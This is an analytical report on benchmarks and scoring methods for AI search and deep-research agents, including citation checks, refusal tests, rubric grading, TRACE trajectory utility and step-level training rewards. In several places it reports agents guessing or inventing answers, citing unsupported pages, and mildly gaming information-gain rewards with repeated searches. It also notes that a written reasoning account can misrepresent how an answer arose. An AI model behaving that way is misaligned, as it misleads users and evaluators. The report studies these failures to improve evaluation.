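GPT-5 cited more of the labelled evidence than o3 did, but also more pages that were not labelled as evidence. About two in five of the pages Opus 4 cited were not labelled as evidence. Opus 4 found much more of the evidence than GPT-4.1 but answered almost the same share of questions correctly. A developer would want to improve how Opus 4 uses the pages it finds and how GPT-4.1 searches, but the answer scores alone don't show this difference.

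Citation scores also depend on the retriever. With BM25, Opus 4's citation precision was only 35.1%.

*BrowseComp-Plus* also reports "coverage" of 98.0% for GPT-5, 86.1% for Opus 4 and 78.0% for o3, but does not define the term. It may mean the share of answers that cite anything at all. If so, o3 cited nothing on 22% of the questions, and its precision figure must exclude those questions, because it could not otherwise exceed 78%. Excluding them would make an agent look more precise if it cited pages only when it was sure of its answer.

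### Other pages may support the same answer

A page missing from the list can still be good evidence. The tourist office's page may describe the storm and the rebuilding well, but the agent loses precision for citing it. The BrowseComp-Plus list probably favours o3, because o3 found most of the pages the students checked.

The distractors may also contain evidence. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined searches in other datasets that were labeled as failures even though the retrieved passages contained the answer. In its data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, distractors collected for the same conversation supplied the answer in 63% to 69% of these cases.

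Scoring against the labels can also be too strict. The answer to a BrowseComp-Plus question appears in a median of two documents and sometimes in ten, but an agent needs only one of them. *From Crawled to Published* therefore gives full recall once the agent has found any one of them. It also leaves out the distractors, because nobody has confirmed that they are useless. *BrowseComp-Plus* had annotators check samples of one another's labels, and they agreed more than 80% of the time. That check covered only pages they had labelled, so it can't reveal good pages that nobody looked at.

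### Finding a page and using it

Labels also let testers sort wrong answers by cause. Liu and colleagues did this for the six agents they ran on BrowseComp-Plus. They called an error a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a gold document, and a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one.

Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the agents and 48% for the other, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had different main weaknesses, although they scored almost the same (69.2% and 68.6%). The boundary between the causes is rough because an agent that found one gold document may still have lacked pages it needed for the other clues.

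On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Both groups faced the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. This is strong evidence that finding the right page matters, although the agents that found it may also have been better at using it.

None of this shows that an agent relied on the page it cited. It may have answered "Hartsmere" from memory and attached the obituary afterwards. Agents also retrieve supporting pages without using them, and *LiveBrowseComp* estimated that several models used less than a third of those they retrieved. Counting citations can't show whether an agent used a page. Planting a wrong birthplace in the obituary, as in the test for copied leaks, would give better evidence.

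### Questions that leave out the path

*Demystifying deep search* (ICLR 2026) introduced WebDetective, a benchmark that scores searching and composing an answer separately. Its questions don't reveal how to reach the answer.

One WebDetective question is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" It gives only the starting point, so the agent has to discover that Kane has a brother named Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole and that Nicole's husband is Graham, then work out that Graham is Kane's father. A HotpotQA-style question would spell out every step by asking for the husband of the stepmother of Kane's brother. A BrowseComp-style question would give the agent conditions to check by describing the father as a radio presenter and former footballer at least 20 years older than his wife.

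The wording alone wouldn't force an agent to take this route, because Wikipedia would normally give the father's name directly. So the benchmark uses a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides each name in the chain until the agent has visited the page before it. Software built each question by taking a simple Wikipedia question, removing the direct link to the answer and finding the shortest other route. A question passed only if a strong model failed to answer it without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed whenever any one fact was missing. Researchers reviewed about 450 questions that passed and kept 200.

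The hidden names make the task somewhat artificial, since finding a footballer's father doesn't normally take three steps. But they let testers know exactly which facts an agent must have.

An agent counts as having a fact if it visited the right page, or if its model can supply the fact when asked directly ("Kane Cornes has brother ___"). The agent can also take a different route from the reference one. For example, one question asks which compilation album includes a particular song. The reference route goes through the single that featured the song, but an agent could use the band's list of albums instead. So a model judge tries to answer the question from the pages the agent visited, and if it succeeds, the agent gets credit for finding enough.

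The composing score, which the benchmark calls the generation score, combines two F1 scores:

use F1 = 2 × (right answers with enough facts) / (questions with enough facts + questions attempted)

refusal F1 = 2 × (justified refusals) / (questions without enough facts + all refusals)

generation score = (share of questions with enough facts) × (use F1 + refusal F1) / 2

These are the results for five of the 25 models:

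| Model | Solved | Search score | Generation score | Use F1 | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 78.0% | 20.9% | 49.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 80.0% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 77.5% | 34.7% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 76.5% | 28.5% | 48.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.5% | 72.0% | 11.2% | 24.2% | 6.6% |

With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between searching and composing is much larger than this margin.

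Part of the gap between GPT-5's 80% for search and its 23% for generation comes from the formula for the generation score. Suppose an agent has enough facts for 79% of the questions, as GPT-5 did, answers all of those correctly, and guesses on the rest. Its refusal F1 is zero, which limits its generation score to about 35%. GPT-5's 23% is therefore not as poor as it looks.

The question counts behind the scores are easier to interpret. GPT-5 had enough facts for 158 questions and, judging by its F1 scores, answered 88 of them (56%) correctly. So it did have trouble combining facts. For example, it might have had the facts about Chad and Nicole but still not named Graham. All 25 models date from 2025 and were limited to 32,000 tokens of context, so current agents would probably do better.

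### Refusing when the evidence is missing

GPT-5's scores also imply that it declined to answer only three of the 200 questions, although it lacked necessary facts for 42. According to the ICLR slides for *Demystifying deep search*, strong systems usually guess when evidence is missing. Grading only the answer encourages guessing, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refuse to answer 889 multi-hop questions that have no proper answer. Some rest on a false premise. For example, if the coastal authority had never rebuilt the lighthouse, a question about the new tower's designer would have no answer, and an agent should say so. Other questions ask for something that nobody knows or leave out a necessary detail. A refusal counts as correct only if the agent identifies the actual problem. Asking the user for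 the missing detail also counts as correct.

The best of ten models did this for 42.9% of the questions. All ten did best on questions with false premises, where a search can turn up a page that contradicts the question. They did worst on questions with missing details, where none scored above 11.6%. If a question doesn't specify which Arkle it means, for example, the agent can just pick one and continue.

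Searching made nine of the ten models worse at refusing. Depending on the model, search overturned 20% to 67% of the correct refusals given without search, and fixed only 4% to 17% of the model's other responses. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them. Qwen3.6-27B did so for only 26%, but it used up its eight searches without answering another 55%. An invented answer is usually more harmful to a user than no answer.

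Xie and colleagues gave the models no instructions about refusing and turned off their thinking modes, so the same models might refuse more often in a product with a careful prompt. A model judge graded the responses, and its grades matched people's on 75 of 86 sampled responses (87%). That level of agreement is high enough to support the large differences between models, but not differences of a few points.

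### Grading a research report by rubric

To grade a research report, testers write a rubric, a list of specific things that a good report should contain. A model judge usually checks each item separately.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) had experts write more than 2,500 criteria for just over 100 prompts. Some criteria carry negative weights, for mistakes. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes the score as the total weight of all the criteria a report meets, including negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a report on treatments has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a penalty of 4 for recommending a withdrawn drug. A report that meets the first two criteria but recommends the drug scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 40%, compared with 80% without the mistake.

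A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so graders can't use it to penalize other errors or reward other good points. Longer rubrics reduce this problem. DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). *DRBench Pro* (2026) instead generates its criteria from a map of the subject, with one criterion for each link between two ideas, so testers can see whether a report was too narrow or too shallow.

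The criteria also have to be clear enough for a judge to apply. *Thomson* (2026) wrote its rubrics so that a professional from the same field could score a report correctly without knowing its niche. To test how reliable model judges are, *ResearchRubrics* compared three of them with nine human experts on 303 responses, using both strict and partial-credit marking.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

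A report can meet every criterion and still cite pages that don't support it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked this for 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. For each cited claim, their software tested whether the link worked, and a model judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. These are five of the models:

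| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few citations will almost always find relevant pages and may wrongly conclude that the answer's facts came from them.

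When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Alternatively, a report based on two searches may make only a few simple claims that are easy to support. Checking the same claims at each limit would help distinguish these explanations.

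The method probably makes the citations look worse than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation, though the model may not have meant it to cover them all. The judge also marks uncertain cases as unsupported. For the topic check, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, and the support check seems to use the same text. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average about 32,000 characters, so the sentence that supports a claim could easily be in the part that was cut. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to align it with human judgment, but this would not catch the missing sentences if the reviewers read the same shortened pages.

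Onweller and colleagues count pages that block automated visitors as broken links, while *Thomson* leaves them out on the grounds that the agent couldn't have read them either. That reasoning fails if the agent and the judge used different page readers.

In systems with several agents, the error may happen before the writing agent starts the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) had people compare each sentence of a report with the notes that the searching agents had passed to the writing agent. When a report gets Arkle's birthplace wrong, the writing agent made the error if the note was correct, and an earlier agent made it if the note was already wrong. Checking the report only against its web sources would not distinguish these cases.

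A supported claim can still be false, because the cited page may be wrong. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* leaves out DeepResearch Bench's citation score partly because the score doesn't establish that a source is reliable. *CompareDR* (2026) lets its judge request one narrow outside fact check per criterion, but only where the result could change the score. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

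## Scoring the steps of a search

Citation measures show which pages an agent found and cited, but not how it searched. It may have repeated one query ten times, or spent half its attempt researching the cricketer Arkle before noticing the mistake. To measure the search itself, testers have to score the whole trajectory. TRACE, which Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, is a detailed example of such scoring.

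### How TRACE scores one attempt

TRACE gives a wrong answer a utility of zero. For a right answer, the utility combines the efficiency of the search, E, with its "cognitive quality", C:

U = E^w₁ × C^w₂

Both weights were 0.5 in the published tests, so the utility is the square root of E × C. Suppose two agents answer "Hartsmere" with an efficiency of 0.9, but one has a quality of 0.8 and the other 0.1. Their utilities are 0.85 and 0.30. Averaging efficiency and quality would have given 0.85 and 0.50. Chen and colleagues multiply them because they think a research process is only as strong as its weakest part.

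Efficiency compares a small bonus for long tasks with the total cost of the search:

E = (1 + 0.05 × ln T) / (1 + ln Σ c_t p_t)

Here T is the number of actions, c_t is the cost of action t, and p_t is a penalty factor for repetition. The factor is normally 1 but rises, to at most 1.5, when two actions in a row bring no new information and return similar text.

TRACE decides whether an action brought new information by comparing the text it returned with the reference answer. It compares the two by meaning, as Qwen3-Embedding-8B does, and s_t is how similar they are. The information gain is

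g_t = max(0, s_t − the highest s so far)

An action therefore earns something only if it returned text closer to the right answer than anything the agent had seen before.

Cognitive quality is the average of two scores. Evidence grounding looks at each of the N claims in the final answer. A model estimates the probability p that the cited evidence supports the claim, and TRACE takes the geometric mean:

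G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Three claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.64 but a geometric mean of 0.26. Under the geometric mean, one invented claim removes most of the agent's score, even if the others are sound.

The other half, reasoning robustness, measures how quickly an agent recovers from a misleading page:

R = e^(−0.1 × D)

D is the average number of steps between a misleading page and the next action with any information gain. An agent that recovers at the next step scores 0.90, and one that takes five steps scores 0.61.

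Because quality is a simple average of G and R, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. If the agent that gave the answer with the invented claim met no misleading pages, it gets full marks for robustness and its quality is 0.63. With an efficiency of 0.9, its utility is 0.75. With the same robustness and efficiency, an agent with no support for any of its claims would still have a utility of 0.67. To get a quality as low as 0.1, an agent has to fail at both grounding and recovery.

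### Which agents moved up and down

Chen and colleagues tested nine agents on 500 tasks of their own, a fifth of which contained planted misleading information. The last column below was added for this report and is the reported utility multiplied by the share of right answers.

| Agent | Correct | Efficiency | Reported utility | Utility × share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
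| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| WebSailor-V2 | 62.5% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AgentFounder | 60.1% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| ReSum | 58.8% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| WebSailor | 54.1% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| ReAct with Qwen-30B | 48.3% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most accurate open agent and ranked third overall by accuracy, but it ranked seventh by utility, behind an agent whose accuracy was 12 points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to long, costly searches. AgentFounder, which runs on a much smaller model, had the highest utility of the open agents.

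The reported utilities apparently average only the correct answers. AgentFounder answered 60% of the tasks correctly and wrong answers score zero, so its average over all attempts could hardly be above 0.60, but the table lists 0.81. Such an average favours an agent that solves only the easier tasks, since its successful searches will tend to be short and tidy. If wrong answers are counted as zeros, DeepSeek-V3.1 still falls, but to sixth, and AgentFounder only draws level with WebSailor-V2. The gap between accuracy and utility is wider on the sample of BrowseComp questions, where AgentFounder got 31.5% correct and has a utility of 0.73.

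Chen and colleagues also compared two agents on tasks that all contained misleading information. The agent with a robustness score of 0.81 dropped from 62.5% correct to 41.3%, and the one with 0.65 dropped from 58.8% to 38.1%. They take this as a sign that their score reveals differences that accuracy does not. If the score measured resistance to misleading pages, the higher-scoring agent should have lost less accuracy, but it lost slightly more.

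### When a necessary page earns nothing

The history society's page names Tobias Arkle but not his birthplace. TRACE measures how much that page resembles the answer, "Hartsmere", and the record dealer's listing might well resemble it more, if only because it mentions a few coastal towns. The history society's page would then have an information gain of zero, even though the whole search depends on it. A second source confirming the birthplace would probably score zero too, because the obituary already came close to the answer.

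This affects some parts of the score more than others. Chen and colleagues don't give the costs they assigned to actions, but if each costs 1, the careful agent's three searches and two opened pages give it an efficiency of 0.41. A repetition penalty of 1.4 on one of those actions lowers that only to 0.40. Robustness falls more. An agent that abandons a misleading page at once, but then has to read three necessary pages before reaching one that resembles the answer, counts as having taken four steps to recover and scores 0.67 instead of 0.90.

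Length matters more than either. The guessing agent, which searched once for "Tobias Arkle born Hartsmere", has an efficiency of 1. If its explanation mentions only the birthplace, the snippet supports everything it claims, and its utility is 0.99. The careful agent, with equally well-supported claims, gets 0.64. The guessing agent still gets 0.75 if it also claims, without a source, that Arkle designed the tower. So an agent that guessed can score higher on a measure meant to expose lucky answers. One remedy would be to require support for every clue in the question, not only for the claims the agent makes.

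Giving wrong answers no credit also discards information about the search. An agent that traces the lighthouse to Arkle and then reports the cricketer's birthplace scores the same as one that never searched. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate computers, gives the same reason for judging the work separately from the result. Successful attempts can include needless detours, and an attempt that the software blocks near the end can include useful finished work. *BrowseComp-V3* measures partial progress by counting the intermediate facts an agent reached, whether or not its answer was right.

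TRACE partly addresses this problem with the minimum hint rate, the smallest opening part of a known solution that an agent needs to succeed 90% of the time. On 50 very hard tasks, AgentFounder and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved only two (4%) unaided, but AgentFounder needed 22% of the solution on average and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 35%. The measure can distinguish agents with the same accuracy, but it requires a complete solution route for every task and many repeated attempts.

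### Other ways to measure progress

Several methods avoid comparing pages with the final answer. Liu and Zhu used the evidence labels of BrowseComp-Plus, and counted a search as productive if the agent found a labelled document it hadn't already seen, either in the search results or in the pages it opened before its next search. The history society's page would count. Only 6% to 23% of searches were productive, depending on the agent. Most of the productive searches came early, and wrong attempts ran about two to three times as long as right ones without finding much more evidence.

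Their results also support penalising repeated queries, but not every change of direction. The least accurate of their six agents sent a near-copy of its previous query 5% of the time. The others did so 1.5% of the time or less, after correcting for calls that the harness rejected. How often an agent switched to a new line of search had little to do with its accuracy.

*ABSeeker* (2026) scores each step against a list of the question's main clues. A step starts with 1 point. It gains 0.8 for finding or confirming a correct clue and 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate, and loses 0.8 for wrongly dismissing a correct clue. Finding Arkle's name would earn 1.8 points, and recognising that the cricketer is the wrong man would earn 1.4. Looking into the cricketer loses no points, which is sensible because an agent often has to investigate a candidate to find out that it is wrong.

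Others define information gain as a fall in uncertainty. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) treats the agent as holding a range of possible answers and useful evidence as narrowing that range. Learning that Arkle designed the tower rules out every other engineer's birthplace, so it counts as progress even though the page never mentions Hartsmere. The weakness is that a misleading page can also make an agent more certain.

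### Labelling errors in recorded GAIA runs

Testers can also read a trajectory and mark what went wrong at each step. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with software engineering experience annotated 148 recorded runs this way, from GAIA and from SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. They marked 841 errors in more than 20 categories, such as invented facts, poor retrieval, repeated tool calls and drifting from the goal. About 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, many of them minor. In the 117 GAIA runs, they rated 270 of 570 errors as high-impact, according to the counts in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025).

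Deshpande and colleagues then tested whether models could find the same errors. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right place and category for 18% of the errors it reported on GAIA. Length was part of the difficulty, since the average GAIA record was 287,000 tokens and the longest was 7.5 million, far more than most of the tested models could read at once.

A year later, in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% when it judged whole runs and 61.6% when it judged each step separately and then looked at the run as a whole. The two views caught different problems. In one GAIA run, an agent couldn't get figures from a YouTube video and made them up. Both views caught the invented figures, but judging single steps also caught a badly formed tool call, while looking at the whole run showed that the agent had kept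 repeating a failing approach.

The 61.6% is only the share of reported errors that were correct, so a judge that reported one obvious error per run and missed the other four could score 100%. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, and their result needs independent replication before testers rely on it.

The labels aren't always a good guide to whether an agent answers correctly. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check each step of an open agent, MiroThinker-30B, for faulty tool use. On 103 GAIA questions, only 28% of the agent's steps were free of errors, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On a sample of BrowseComp, 75% of its steps were free of errors, but it answered only 17% correctly. Many of the GAIA errors were harmless, such as typing a web address into the search tool, and the agent recovered from them.

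Yu and colleagues also had the judge label each attempt's main failure, such as stopping too early or writing poor queries. The share of attempts with no such failure closely matched accuracy (both were 17% for MiroThinker on BrowseComp), which they take as support for the labels. But the judge could see the reference answer, and its definition of a successful search required evidence matching that answer, so the agreement largely follows from how the judging was set up. To avoid this, *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) instructs its judge not to use information about which attempts succeeded. The judge scores anonymous trajectories from 0 to 2 on each of five points, including whether each query targeted the missing fact and whether the agent stopped at the right time.

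Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked the claims that six research agents made while working and in their final reports. Between 22% and 32% of the claims lacked support in the pages the agents had retrieved or cited the wrong page. OpenAI's agent also neglected 4% of the conditions that users had set, and Salesforce's neglected 28%. These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Zhan and colleagues mostly chose tasks on which two other agents had made many such errors.

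### Many routes to one answer

GAIA grades only the answer, partly because a question can have many valid solutions, and this is a serious objection to scoring steps. Liu and Zhu describe two questions on which different search styles succeeded. One asks for the official bird of a place identified by several clues, including that it has the fifth-tallest capitol building. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another until it reached Idaho and correctly answered mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 settled early on Uttarakhand, in India, made the remaining clues fit, and wrongly answered with a Himalayan bird. On the other question, GLM 5.1 quickly fixed on the right person and solved the problem in 19 search turns, while Kimi K2.6 tried one new idea after another for 90 turns and failed. Across all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 succeeded on 109 that Kimi K2.6 missed, and Kimi K2.6 on 68 that GLM 5.1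 missed, so a grader that preferred either style would often have marked down the one that worked.

The best way to score a search is to grade what the agent found instead of the order in which it found it. For one of its questions, *UNIBROWSE* (2026) lists five pieces of evidence that any successful attempt should cover, and allows the agent to collect them in different orders. It describes two correct attempts that found all five. One took 1.2 browsing actions per piece of evidence, and the other took 2.0 because it had to reword its searches and recover from a dead end. Testers can report that difference without marking the longer attempt wrong. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses no reference route. Its judge compares two agents' research paths on the same question and separately compares their answers.

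But a list of evidence can omit a valid route, just as a list of evidence documents can omit a good page. The list is also hardest to write for the questions where agents differ most.

### What a trajectory can't show

Another objection is that the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced its answer. The guessing agent could write that the album cover led it to Arkle, when its model had simply remembered the name.

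Testers can reduce this risk by scoring the recorded searches and pages instead of the agent's account of them, as TRACE mostly does. But the record has to be complete. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the commercial agents' attempts from web pages, and they call the result "observable proxies" of the process. If a company's website leaves out a page that its agent read, a well-supported claim will look invented.

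Even a complete record of a search can't prove that the search led to the answer. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained small search agents on 9,000 questions with a widely used copy of Wikipedia, and found that the copy lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of the questions. One agent still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once. Although it could search, much of that success probably came from memory. Planting false evidence, such as a wrong birthplace for Arkle, is a better test of whether an agent's answer comes from its search.

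Cost is the other practical obstacle. TRAIL's annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per run, at $12.66 per run. At that rate, labelling one agent's attempts at all 1,266 BrowseComp questions would take 630 to 840 hours and cost about $16,000, and testers would have to repeat the work for each new agent. Model judges are cheaper, but testers then depend on the judge's accuracy. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) cites expense and poor calibration as reasons not to use a separate model to score every step in training.

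Labelling the evidence instead of the attempts saves much of the work. BrowseComp-Plus took more than 400 hours of checking, but its labels work for any agent that searches the same collection, and software can apply them without a judge. Testers can label a sample of attempts to find errors that only a reader can spot. Fifty labelled attempts are enough to show that an agent usually stops too early, but not to rank it against another agent that scores within a few points of it.

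### Rewarding the steps in training

Work on mathematics, where a model can reach the right number through a faulty derivation, had already distinguished judging steps from judging outcomes. *SubSearch* (2026) traces the use of models that reward individual reasoning steps to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Uesato and colleagues for the point that scoring only the outcome gives the same reward to a flawless attempt and one that recovered from a mistake.

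Steps in a search are harder to judge than steps in a mathematical solution. A reader can often check whether a line of algebra follows from the one above, but can't tell from a query alone, however sensible, whether it will return anything useful.

In *CAFE*, an agent can ask for feedback in the middle of a search. If the search then succeeds, training can give more credit to the steps after the feedback and less to the earlier steps that went wrong. Across seven question-answering datasets, a small agent trained this way scored 52.5% on average, compared with 49.7% when trained with ordinary outcome rewards.

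Zhao and colleagues compared outcome rewards with three ways of crediting steps, using the same code and data for all of them. Rewarding the outcome alone, with a method called Search-R1, gave the best average in three of five settings. They then examined how the trained agents searched on 2,000 other questions:

| Training method | What it rewards | Correct | Searches per question | Results the agent had already seen |
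|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | The final answer only | 64.0% | 2.0 | 4.2% |
| GiGPO | Steps that did better than others from a similar point | 63.5% | 1.7 | 10.5% |
| IGPO | Steps that make the right answer more likely | 66.1% | 3.0 | 40.2% |
| Tree-GRPO | Steps that did better than other branches of the same attempt | 59.5% | 2.1 | 26.5% |

IGPO rewards the agent for information gain at every step. When an answer is wrong, most of the agent's reward comes from these steps, so training pushes it to search more, and two fifths of its search results were repeats. This is a mild form of gaming the reward, but it did little harm here, as IGPO had the highest accuracy on these questions. With a weaker model without instruction training, though, IGPO averaged 29.7% on the five test sets, while Search-R1 averaged 45.5%. Zhao and colleagues think the weaker model's estimates of the right answer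 were too noisy to learn from.

These agents used small models, ran at most four search turns per question in that comparison, and searched only Wikipedia. Crediting steps might help more on a BrowseComp question, where the agent otherwise gets a single reward after dozens of searches.

Even when Wikipedia lacked the evidence for a question, agents earned outcome rewards for answers that probably came from memory. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than changing the reward method did.

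Developers have tried several safeguards against gaming. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) rewards a step only if it adds new facts, penalises repeated searches, and gives no final reward for a right answer if the agent collected no evidence. *InfoAgent* (2025) gives failed attempts partial credit for the relevant items they found, but caps it so that only a right answer can earn the top reward. *ARBOR* (2026) tells the model that writes its rubrics to target search behaviour, because a rubric that only rechecks the answer adds nothing to an outcome reward.

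Chen and colleagues suggest also using TRACE's utility as a training reward. Because wrong answers score zero, an agent couldn't earn reward just by searching a lot. But it could still raise its score by searching less and making fewer claims, which is how the guessing agent scored higher. A developer who trained on the utility would need a different process score for testing.
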